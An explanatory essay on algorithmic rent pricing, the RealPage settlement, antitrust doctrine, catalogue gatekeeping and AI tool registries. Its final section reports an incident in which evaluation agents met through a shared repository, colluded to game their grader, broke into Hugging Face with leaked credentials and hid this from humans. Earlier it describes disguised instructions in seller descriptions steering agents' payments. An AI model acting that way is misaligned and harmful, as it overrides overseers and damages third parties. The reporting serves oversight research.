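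Rents in the two models differed by an average of $25 per apartment a month in 2019. About 4.2 million apartments used the software, so the total is roughly $1.3 billion a year (Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion).

Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithms, and they say they can't tell how any coordination arose or whether it was illegal. Their test shows only which of two models fits the data better, and the result depends on their estimates of what renters want. The data end in 2019, before RealPage launched AIRM.

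The result for LRO fits poorly with the government's theory, because LRO's users also seemed to price jointly even though the software did not automatically draw on a pool of competitors' confidential records. Perhaps the details that landlords typed in were enough, or a shared algorithm can align prices without pooled data. The test may also be detecting something other than coordination.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave a higher figure of about $70 a month for each affected apartment, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Its economists took Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of price sensitivity and assumed that landlords using the software coordinated, so the figure isn't independent evidence. A simplified version of the calculation shows how that assumption produces the figure. A landlord that maximises profit sets its rent at its cost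 times e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage of demand it loses when it raises the rent by 1 per cent. With no coordination, e is 4.79. If every landlord coordinated, it would be 1.93. If a quarter of them do, a straight line between the two gives 4.08, which makes the rent about 5 per cent higher than without coordination, or about $70 on a rent of $1,500.

Even $25 may seem low for a cartel that includes so many large landlords. An article published by PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers an explanation. When nearly every apartment is full, a landlord that raises its rent loses few tenants to rivals because they have no room, so landlords gain little from coordinating. The article also notes that a landlord acting alone may leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better offer, so vacancies are weak evidence of collusion.

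Better forecasts could also raise some rents without any coordination. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues set out a model for separating the effect of pooled information from that of collusion. On current evidence, shared software probably raised rents modestly in the 2010s, but it is much less clear which feature was responsible.

### The settlement with RealPage

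The settlement that the Justice Department proposed on 24 November 2025 treats two stages of the software differently. In training, RealPage analyses past data to build a general model, such as one that predicts renewals. At runtime, the program applies that model to a particular building and recommends a rent. The main terms in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) were these:

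| Subject | New limit | What RealPage may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations at runtime | No private data from competing landlords | Use public data and the landlord's own records |
| Training data | Competitors' private data must be at least 12 months old and not from a current lease | Train on older leases from many landlords |
| Competitors' private rents | Only for training one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew at the rent offered | Use advertised rents |
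| Geography | Three existing models may not identify local effects below the level of a state, and new models may not identify any below the national level | Learn statewide or national patterns |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits | Offer the feature |
| Guardrails | Daily limits must be the same for increases and cuts | Let each landlord choose the percentage |
| Pressure to accept | No rewards for accepting a price and no obstacles to rejecting one | Let landlords record why they rejected a price |
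| Surveys, advisers and meetings | No new surveys of private data for pricing, no passing on competitors' data, and no talk of pricing strategy at user meetings | Advise one landlord at a time, using public data and that landlord's records |

The age limit depends on the length of the lease. A 12-month lease signed in May 2025 becomes available for training in May 2026. A two-year lease signed the same day becomes available around September 2026, while it is still running, because under the settlement a lease no longer counts as current once its data are 16 months old. The government reasoned that a 16-month wait would exclude virtually all current leases, because only about 7 per cent of leases run longer than a year.

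The runtime ban has two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage's software may use some records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data it collected before the end of September 2024. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may extend that period by up to 18 months.

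Judge William Osteen approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) called the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. However, WSOC-TV reported that the judge had approved the final judgment, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, also reported that he had signed off. Final approval also fits the procedure. In a government antitrust case, the court decides whether to enter a proposed judgment after the public has commented on it and the government has replied. The government had already answered the eight comments it received, according to the Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Preliminary approval is a normal step in class actions, such as the one renters had brought against RealPage.

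MLex also wrongly included the states in the settlement. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, by Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, points out that the states that had sued alongside the federal government did not sign it. RealPage argued that the federal deal left the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagreed, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

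### Is the settlement strong enough?

Critics can point out that RealPage paid no penalty to the federal government, admitted nothing, and described the changes to its software as "already made or planned". The airlines too had been following most of their new rules for at least a year before they settled.

The more serious objection is that the settlement restricts the program's data and features but not its goal. Tenants' sensitivity to price probably changes slowly, so a model can still learn most of what it needs about tenants from old leases, even though last year's rents are a poor guide to today's. A program could then recommend high rents to all its clients without using any competitor's current data. Calder-Wang and Kim's result for LRO suggests that this risk is not just theoretical.

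*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government told the court the settlement fully resolved its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. The government's best argument is that the runtime ban cuts the most direct link between one landlord's private records and another's rent. The limits on geography also help, because landlords compete within a city and a statewide model can't show what is happening in any one city. The feature rules make it easier for a landlord to undercut others, which breaks up coordination in the petrol example. The government might also have lost at trial, since courts disagree about how to treat pricing software.

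The terms address pooled data and pressure well, but a common algorithm less well. How well they work in practice depends a good deal on the monitor, who will probably be gone by 2031.

The RealPage terms have already become a benchmark. In July 2026 the government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. The settlement's ban on outside programs trained on other landlords' private data, however old, is stricter than the RealPage terms, but the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) also lets Willow Bridge use any program that meets those terms. A proposed settlement with another manager, Pinnacle, followed in September. Courthouse News and MLex reported that Greystar and LivCor, two of the largest landlords in the case, each agreed to pay $7 million to nine states.

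Renters got more money from their own lawsuit. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with RealPage and many landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and the defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. If 4.2 million apartments used the software throughout that period, the fund comes to about $1 per apartment a month. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that landlords gained $25 per apartment a month, so if they are right, landlords kept most of the gain.

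### When is a shared supplier a conspiracy?

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub and spokes, where the spokes are the hub's contracts with each rival. Such contracts are ordinary business, so a plaintiff alleging price fixing must normally also show a "rim", an agreement among the rivals themselves. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each knew that the chain had asked the others and that the plan needed their cooperation.

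A landlord that gives its lease records to RealPage is in a somewhat similar position. Sharing them to help competitors would be risky unless those competitors were sharing theirs too. But the landlords joined over many years, and nobody sent them a common invitation.

The Tennessee court allowed the renters' case to go ahead in 2023, but under the rule of reason, which required them to prove harm to competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the features that made the court hesitate to treat the scheme as ordinary price fixing. The landlords had signed up at different times, had not communicated directly and had not fully delegated their pricing to the algorithm. The alleged conspiracy also had no means of enforcement, and algorithmic pricing was new. But in December 2024, a federal court in Seattle held that renters suing RealPage's competitor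 Yardi had alleged an agreement that would be illegal per se. Under the per se rule, renters wouldn't need a study like Calder-Wang and Kim's to show that the software had raised rents.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered hotel software in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025). Guests had sued several Las Vegas hotels that licensed pricing programs from the same company. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued only that the licences, taken together, restrained trade. The court disagreed, noting that the licences did not require any hotel to follow the software's recommendations and that the guests had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. Hotels do not break the law merely by independently choosing the same supplier.

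*Cendyn* therefore protects the use of a common algorithm when each client controls its own prices and data, and the same reasoning would probably cover rivals whose agents run on the same language model. The ruling does not settle what happens when a supplier pools private data or presses its clients to accept the prices it recommends. The court also did not have to decide when rivals who adopt the same program have tacitly agreed to do so, because the guests had dropped that claim.

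A supplier that pools competitors' data can also be sued even if it doesn't set prices. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures on prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them back in regular reports. The government alleged that processors used the reports to raise prices and restrict supply, and that Agri Stats refused to sell them to meat buyers. A federal judge in Minnesota declined to dismiss the case in May 2024. The government argues that the exchange of information was itself an unlawful agreement. If courts accept that theory for pricing software, a plaintiff would have to prove that rivals agreed to pool their data and that the pooling harmed competition, but not that they agreed on prices.

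### State laws on common pricing algorithms

California and New York both passed laws in October 2025 that don't depend on how federal courts resolve these questions. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to recommend or influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. Using one is not illegal by itself.

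The law also makes it easier to start a case in California's courts. Federal courts dismiss many antitrust suits at the outset because the facts alleged are as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy. Under the California law, a plaintiff must allege a plausible conspiracy but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a lot in cases about software, because the best evidence is usually in the supplier's code, which a plaintiff can't see until the case is under way.

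New York's law covers only housing but goes further. As Albertson and colleagues describe it, the law broadly prohibits rent-setting software that uses data from multiple unaffiliated landlords, whether public or private. The ban covers the use of a common algorithm, which *Cendyn* allows and the RealPage settlement largely does not restrict. It may also stop a small landlord from using a program that only reads competitors' advertisements, which the landlord could lawfully read itself. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about the last recession, New York's renters may also miss out on some rent cuts in the next one.

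## Controlling who is listed: from reservation systems to agent tool registries

Suppliers of pricing software affect competition through the prices they recommend, but the operator of a shared catalogue can affect it without setting or recommending prices, by deciding which sellers are listed, what each entry must contain and which entries users see first. A seller that customers never see gains little by lowering its prices. A mandatory field can also give others in the trade the information they need to punish a seller for discounting.

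### Flights on a travel agent's screen

In the early 1980s, US travel agents booked most flights through computer reservation systems owned by airlines, the kind to which ATP sent its fares. American owned Sabre and United owned Apollo, and both systems listed their owners' flights ahead of other airlines'. An agent with a customer on the phone tended to book one of the first flights on the screen. Robert Crandall, who ran American, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building Sabre.

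A low position also made price cuts less profitable. Suppose an airline carries 60 passengers a day on a route at $200 each and considers cutting the fare to $180. If agents notice the new fare and it attracts 20 more passengers, daily revenue rises from $12,000 to $14,400. If the flight is on the second screen and only five more passengers book it, revenue falls to $11,700, so the airline keeps the higher fare.

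The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays in 1984. Each travel agency relied mainly on one system, so an airline that left a biased system would lose the customers of the agencies that used it. The systems therefore did not have to compete for airlines, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations*. For this reason, the rules also barred discriminatory booking fees and eventually required an airline with a large stake in one system to join competing systems if the terms were commercially reasonable. Otherwise, the airline could have weakened a rival system by withholding its flights.

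By late 2003 all the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and the department decided that most of the rules had lost their purpose. It let them expire on 31 January 2004 but kept the ban on biased displays until 31 July, because it thought systems might otherwise start biasing their displays at once. It also accepted that each system still had market power over most airlines and might bias its displays in favour of those that paid, even if its owner had no flights of its own to promote. In 2016 the department banned undisclosed bias in flight displays.

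### The commission field in property listings

American real estate brokers share their listings through local databases called multiple listing services. Until August 2024 their trade body, the National Association of Realtors, required each listing to include an offer of payment, however small, to whichever broker brought the buyer.

On a $400,000 house, a commission offer of 2.5 per cent is worth $10,000 to the buyer's broker and an offer of 1 per cent is worth $4,000. If a client might like either of two such houses, the broker earns $6,000 more when the client buys the one with the higher offer. The Justice Department alleged in 2020 that brokers could filter out listings with low offers, while buyers often could not see the offers. A low offer was in effect a price cut that every broker in the area could see at once and punish by showing clients other homes.

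Each broker earned more by avoiding listings that offered low commissions, so brokers did not need to agree to do this. The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong found in 2017 that homes around Boston with lower commissions were 5 per cent less likely to sell and took 12 per cent longer to do so.

In October 2023 a Missouri jury found that the association and several large brokerages had conspired to inflate commissions. The association settled in March 2024 for $418 million and agreed to remove the offers from the listing services. The change took effect on 17 August 2024. Brokers must now also sign a written agreement with a buyer, stating their fee, before showing the buyer a home.

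Commissions did not fall in the first year. Redfin, a brokerage that publishes housing data, put the average payment to buyers' brokers at 2.36 per cent of the sale price in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.43 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, an increase of $280 on a $400,000 house.

One likely reason is that sellers can still make the same offers outside the database, so a broker can learn the figure by phoning. Many buyers may also have signed agreements at the customary rate and then asked the seller to pay. The figures have no comparison group, and a slow housing market may have made sellers more willing to pay, so commissions might have risen further without the settlement. Still, the result resembles what happened after the airline decrees, which suggests that a database field can make coordination easier without being the only thing that sustains it.

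### A parts exchange owned by carmakers

Covisint was an online marketplace for car parts that General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler announced in February 2000. Renault and Nissan soon joined. Its owners were rival buyers rather than rival sellers. They might have used the exchange to see what each of them paid for parts, to push suppliers' prices down together, or to keep out other carmakers and competing exchanges.

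The Federal Trade Commission closed its review in September 2000 without deciding whether these fears were justified, because Covisint was not yet operating and had no bylaws, operating rules or terms of access. The commission kept the right to return to the matter because Covisint's owners represented so much of the car market.

The next month, its staff published a report on such exchanges. To stop owners from learning one another's business, they suggested firewalls, technical and organisational barriers that hide each participant's orders and prices from the others. They treated open access and owners' freedom to trade elsewhere as ways to reduce the risk of exclusion. Covisint provided little test of this advice because it attracted less business than its owners had hoped, and by early 2004 they had sold it.

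### How an AI agent finds a tool

Agents increasingly find their tools through catalogues too. Many of these catalogues use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. A weather server, for example, might offer one tool for forecasts and another for storm warnings.

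Developers can publish a server in the official MCP Registry, which opened in September 2025 and was still in preview at the end of November 2026. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation. Anyone with a GitHub account or an internet domain may publish, as long as the server is publicly available. Under its publishing rules, the account or domain determines the server's name. A developer with the GitHub username "alice" can publish "io.github.alice/weather-server", but can't publish under a company's name without proving the right to do so.

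An entry contains the server's name, where to find it, how to run it and a short description. The registry does not store the server's code, and an entry does not list the server's tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them. A server's tools can therefore start doing something different without any change to its entry.

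The official registry is mainly for other catalogues to copy. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Aggregators* describes how marketplaces can download the registry's entries about once an hour and add user ratings, download counts or security scans. A user, developer or employer then chooses servers from one of these marketplaces and connects them to an agent.

The agent makes the final choice of tool. Its software requests a list of tools from each connected server and passes their names, descriptions and required inputs to the language model. The model picks a tool based on this text and fills in the inputs. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail. The model can't test all 18 before choosing, so it depends heavily on their developers'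 descriptions.

A tool can thus be excluded at several points. Its developer may not have published it, a marketplace may have left it out or ranked it low, the user may not have connected it, or the model may have selected another tool based on its description.

### The size and rules of the main catalogues

The official registry grew from 3,510 active servers on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July, according to *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026). Kraishan counted 21,643 in August. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* reported 78,140 on 5 December, but that site may count differently, so the growth after August is less certain than the earlier growth.

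Some marketplaces are larger. Tang and colleagues found 137,327 listings on the Chinese site mcpmarket.cn, 61,213 on the American site Glama, and 45,340 on Baidu's MCP World. Across 17 marketplaces they collected 368,754 usable listings for 124,267 different servers, or about three listings per server. The catalogues still differ a good deal. In an earlier comparison, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found 862 servers listed on all three of MCP.so, Pulse and Glama, but 3,494 listed only on MCP.so. An agent's choice of tools therefore depends partly on which catalogue its developer searched.

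The official Model Context Protocol registry has deliberately loose rules. Its *Moderation Policy* provides for removing malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. Poorly made servers, duplicates and servers with security weaknesses can stay, and the policy warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry checks who published an entry but leaves code scanning to package hosts and marketplaces.

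The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry also does not rank servers. Its design principles rule out preferential treatment and built-in quality judgments, and the charter of the group that runs it excludes choosing between servers from the group's work. These rules keep the operator from favouring its backers' tools, the way airlines favoured their own flights in their reservation systems. But someone has to narrow down tens of thousands of servers, and the registry leaves that job to companies whose rules may be less public.

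*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) shows how much narrowing there is to do. Of 400 servers drawn at random from those that run on a user's own computer, only 48.8 per cent completed a first connection. Another 13.3 per cent failed because login details were missing, and 37.5 per cent never started. Under the policy, non-functioning servers should be removed, so moderators have evidently not kept up.

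Employers can be much stricter. GitHub announced in November 2025 that companies using the code editor VS Code could set up their own registry. They can treat it as a "recommended vendor list" or block every server that isn't on it (GitHub, *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview*, 2025). Being left off a large employer's list could matter far more to a toolmaker than anything the official registry does.

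Use already appears to be concentrated in a few servers. AgentMarketIndex could measure downloads for 24,806 servers, and the top ten accounted for about 65 per cent of the total. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated systems may download the same package many times and some popular packages have other uses. The figures also can't show whether the leading tools are better or just easier to find.

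### When tools get in one another's way

A crowded catalogue can distort choices even if nobody intends it to. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective together. For example, an agent might switch to a different version of a project in a web browser and wrongly assume that a command-line tool has switched too.

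Microsoft's researchers surveyed 1,470 working servers in 2025 and found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. The name "search" alone appeared on 32 servers. If an agent connects to two of these servers, it may have no way to specify which "search" it wants. Some agent software adds the server's name to the tool's name, while other software stops with an error.

The number of tools a server offers also matters. Most servers in the survey offered four or fewer, but the largest offered 256. At the time, OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 tools at once and allowed no more than 128. Microsoft cited research in which a large set of tools lowered some models' performance by up to 85 per cent. One server with hundreds of tools can therefore make it harder for an agent to use other servers' tools, much as an airline could push rivals off the first screen by listing the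 same flight many times.

Newer models probably cope better, but presentation still matters. Tang and colleagues gave four models the same candidate tools, both as a flat list and sorted by function. Sorting raised every model's task completion rate, by up to 12 percentage points when there were many candidates. An operator therefore helps its users by arranging a catalogue well, and could do harm by arranging it to suit a favoured supplier.

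### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on how agents choose sellers. It simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search the catalogue, message businesses, receive offers and pay. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

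Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and anything else was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable restaurant that charged $18 left the customer $22 better off, while one that charged the same but had no outdoor seating left the customer $18 worse off.

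When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse again when the search returned more results. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

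Bansal and colleagues then tested two kinds of bias. In the first test, three identical businesses appeared in different positions in the search results. The leading models chose each position about equally often, unlike the travel agents who booked from the top of the screen. One small model picked the third business 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors.

The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the market. The bias was weakest with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model accepted the first offer in 60 per cent of cases and the third in 13 per cent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer.

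A customer who takes the first acceptable offer loses out when a later one would have been better, though a shopper in a hurry may sensibly stop there. When customers choose this way, a business that spends its money on replying two seconds sooner will beat one that spends it on lower prices, just as an airline on the second screen gained little by cutting its fare. The market's operator could change this without setting any price, for example by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together.

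The experiment used 2025 models and invented businesses, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. Later models may be less biased, but every model tested showed the bias, so it would be unwise to assume it has gone away.

### What sellers write about themselves

Because models choose tools and sellers largely from text, whoever writes the text can influence the choice. Kraishan cites laboratory research showing that instructions hidden in a tool's description can steer a model. Bansal and colleagues had businesses in their market add false claims or disguised instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and two other leading models mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to mislead, and disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

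Sellers in a market can also profit from ordinary lies about quality. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Only the seller knew a product's true quality before the sale. When buyers had only ratings to rely on, sellers learned to advertise poor goods as good ones. Ratings appeared only after a delay, so a dishonest seller could make several sales before its reputation suffered.

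Sellers deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. Suppose a product advertised as good sells for $10 and costs $6 to make well or $3 to make badly. An honest seller earns $4 and a dishonest one $7. With a $5 deposit, a dishonest seller who is caught earns $2, so lying earns less than honesty on average once buyers successfully challenge more than 60 per cent of false claims. A buyer who proves a claim false receives the deposit minus the cost of the challenge, which gives buyers a reason to check. The result comes from a simulation with a single model, but earlier work with AI sellers and human buyers found the same pattern.

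### Which functions the catalogues perform

Tool registries and agent marketplaces are mainly gatekeepers today, though some already perform parts of the other four functions:

| Function | Today | What could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying messages | Publishers can change their descriptions whenever they like | Prices that sellers could announce and withdraw before anyone buys |
| Showing rivals' conduct | Anyone can see rivals' descriptions, web addresses and versions | Live prices or sales figures for each seller |
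| Pooling records | Some marketplaces collect ratings, download counts and security scans | Reports that agents file automatically on each tool or seller |
| Making decisions | The user or the agent's model chooses | A search service that picks one tool or seller for many competing agents |
| Controlling access | The official registry checks names and removes some entries, marketplaces decide what to show, and employers can block the rest | Paid ranking, or approval that an agent needs before it can trade at all |

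Agents can't read a catalogue of 78,000 servers, so the most likely next step is a shared decision-maker. The *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding tools and other agents, is built around search, so an agent can query a search service instead of loading the whole catalogue. Whoever runs that service decides which few candidates the agent considers. If competing shops all use the same service to find suppliers, they may end up with the same supplier without knowing it.

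A marketplace that published every seller's current price would work like the fuel price databases in Chile and Germany, except that buyers and rival sellers could both react within seconds. The official MCP registry can't do this at present because its entries contain no prices.

Using a registry to pass messages between competitors requires less new technology. Each entry in the official registry has a description of up to 100 characters, which its publisher can rewrite for free. That is more room than an airline had in a footnote designator. There appears to be no documented case of competitors using these descriptions to coordinate, although AI agents have already found one another through a package repository.

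### Documented abuse and possible abuse

The clearest documented abuse so far is malware. OpenClaw, an AI agent that users run on their own computers, has a registry called ClawHub for "skills", packages that give the agent new abilities. *341 Malicious Skills, Zero Registry Checks* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that 341 malicious skills with professional-looking documentation appeared there between 27 and 29 January 2026. Some recorded what users typed and others stole data. ClawHub failed to keep attackers out, whereas the airlines and brokers had used their control of a catalogue against competitors.

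Changes to existing entries are harder to interpret. Kraishan found 8,900 servers in the official registry with more than one published version. About half had changed what they advertised, and 370 had moved to a different internet host while keeping the same name. Users who had already installed them got no warning. A dishonest publisher could use such a move to replace a trusted tool with a harmful one, but companies also change hosts for ordinary reasons, and Kraishan did not show wrongdoing in any of the 370 cases. Servers with unannounced changes were more likely to have serious security weaknesses, but developers' carelessness could explain both.

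Favouritism by a registry operator is possible but has not been shown. The conditions for it exist, since GitHub runs an MCP registry and also publishes a server with 91 tools that competes for agents' attention. Airlines that suspected bias in the 1980s could look at a travel agent's screen and see where their flights were listed. Bias is harder for a toolmaker to detect, because results may differ with every query and there is no public record of the model's choice. AgentMarketIndex notes that no MCP registry publishes usage figures, so a developer whose tool is rarely chosen can't easily tell whether agents rejected it or never saw it.

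## AI agents that found each other through shared servers and memory

Programs download ready-made components from another kind of shared catalogue, the package repository. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart noticed one another through such a repository. They turned part of it into a message board and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most detailed account of what happened.

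### How the agents met

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Most of those that later joined the message board ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

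The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness gives no way to reach the flag. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and many searched the repository. Wijk and colleagues explain that the repository was the one thing all the agents shared, and that its makers had not designed it to hide users from each other. An agent could see what others were downloading and leave short pieces of text for them to find.

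On the evening of 8 July, an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 37,000 of the messages offered information or ideas, and 19,000 asked for something.

### What they were trying to do

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they got it. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. The agents' mistake led to days of work by hundreds of them, including the attack on Hugging Face.

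The mistake gave agents with different tasks the common goal of finding a general way to fool the grader. It also made cooperation easier than it is for a cartel, because the agents were not competing for a fixed number of passes. An agent usually had nothing to gain by keeping a discovery to itself, so the group had little need to detect and punish agents that didn't cooperate. This was still collusion, because the agents worked together against the company they were supposed to answer to.

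The attack began when agents looked for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which they hoped Hugging Face held and would show how the grader worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning it got into a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to help. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined in, and about 700 took part altogether.

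Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the grader, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most had several motives. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

The agents generally knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did.

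### Roles and rules on the board

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived with a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the main organiser. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so 9 of 30 agents chosen at random had received an assignment that traced back to it. Other agents organised the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes".

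The agents also developed rules for sharing files and systems. Each "owner" was in charge of a file or system. Agents used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped replying. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

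The rules didn't always work well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered. But a veto did stop another plan, to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. The agent proposing it asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access.

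Some of these customs spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox on the board never received a message in it. A few hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for this purpose. A later group of agents, which found the board after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, picked up the habit of signing from it.

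### Why some agents risked their own task

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk ending its own run. For example, the agents wanted to know what the grader did after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent had stopped running. An agent could leave behind a program that reported to the board, but this risked disrupting its own grading.

An agent had little to lose from such a sacrifice if it had little budget left or expected to fail anyway. Many agents that had seen the calculated flag thought the grader would fail them whatever they did, which they called being "poisoned". Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3. An agent that values another's pass at even 1 per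 cent of its own should volunteer.

The organiser appointed recruiters to look for such agents, and some recruiters pressured them. One reminded a hesitant agent that it was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent had promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went through with it, giving fairness as one of its reasons. Another volunteer announced a risky test and never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat it.

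Agents also described helping as altruistic, and many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. But the agent that first proposed leaving reporting programs behind removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged that what the group would learn did not justify the risk to its task. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain much of the behaviour, but OpenAI had not included the agents' training in the investigation.

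### How far to trust the account

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and the questions and could redact anything non-public. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts and think these cover just over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones.

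A bigger problem was that no one could read all the text in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

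Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the review to a plane crash investigation after someone has destroyed the wreckage. His criticism is fair about the causes, but it weakens the basic story less, because the agents' own messages document it in great detail.

### The German wiki

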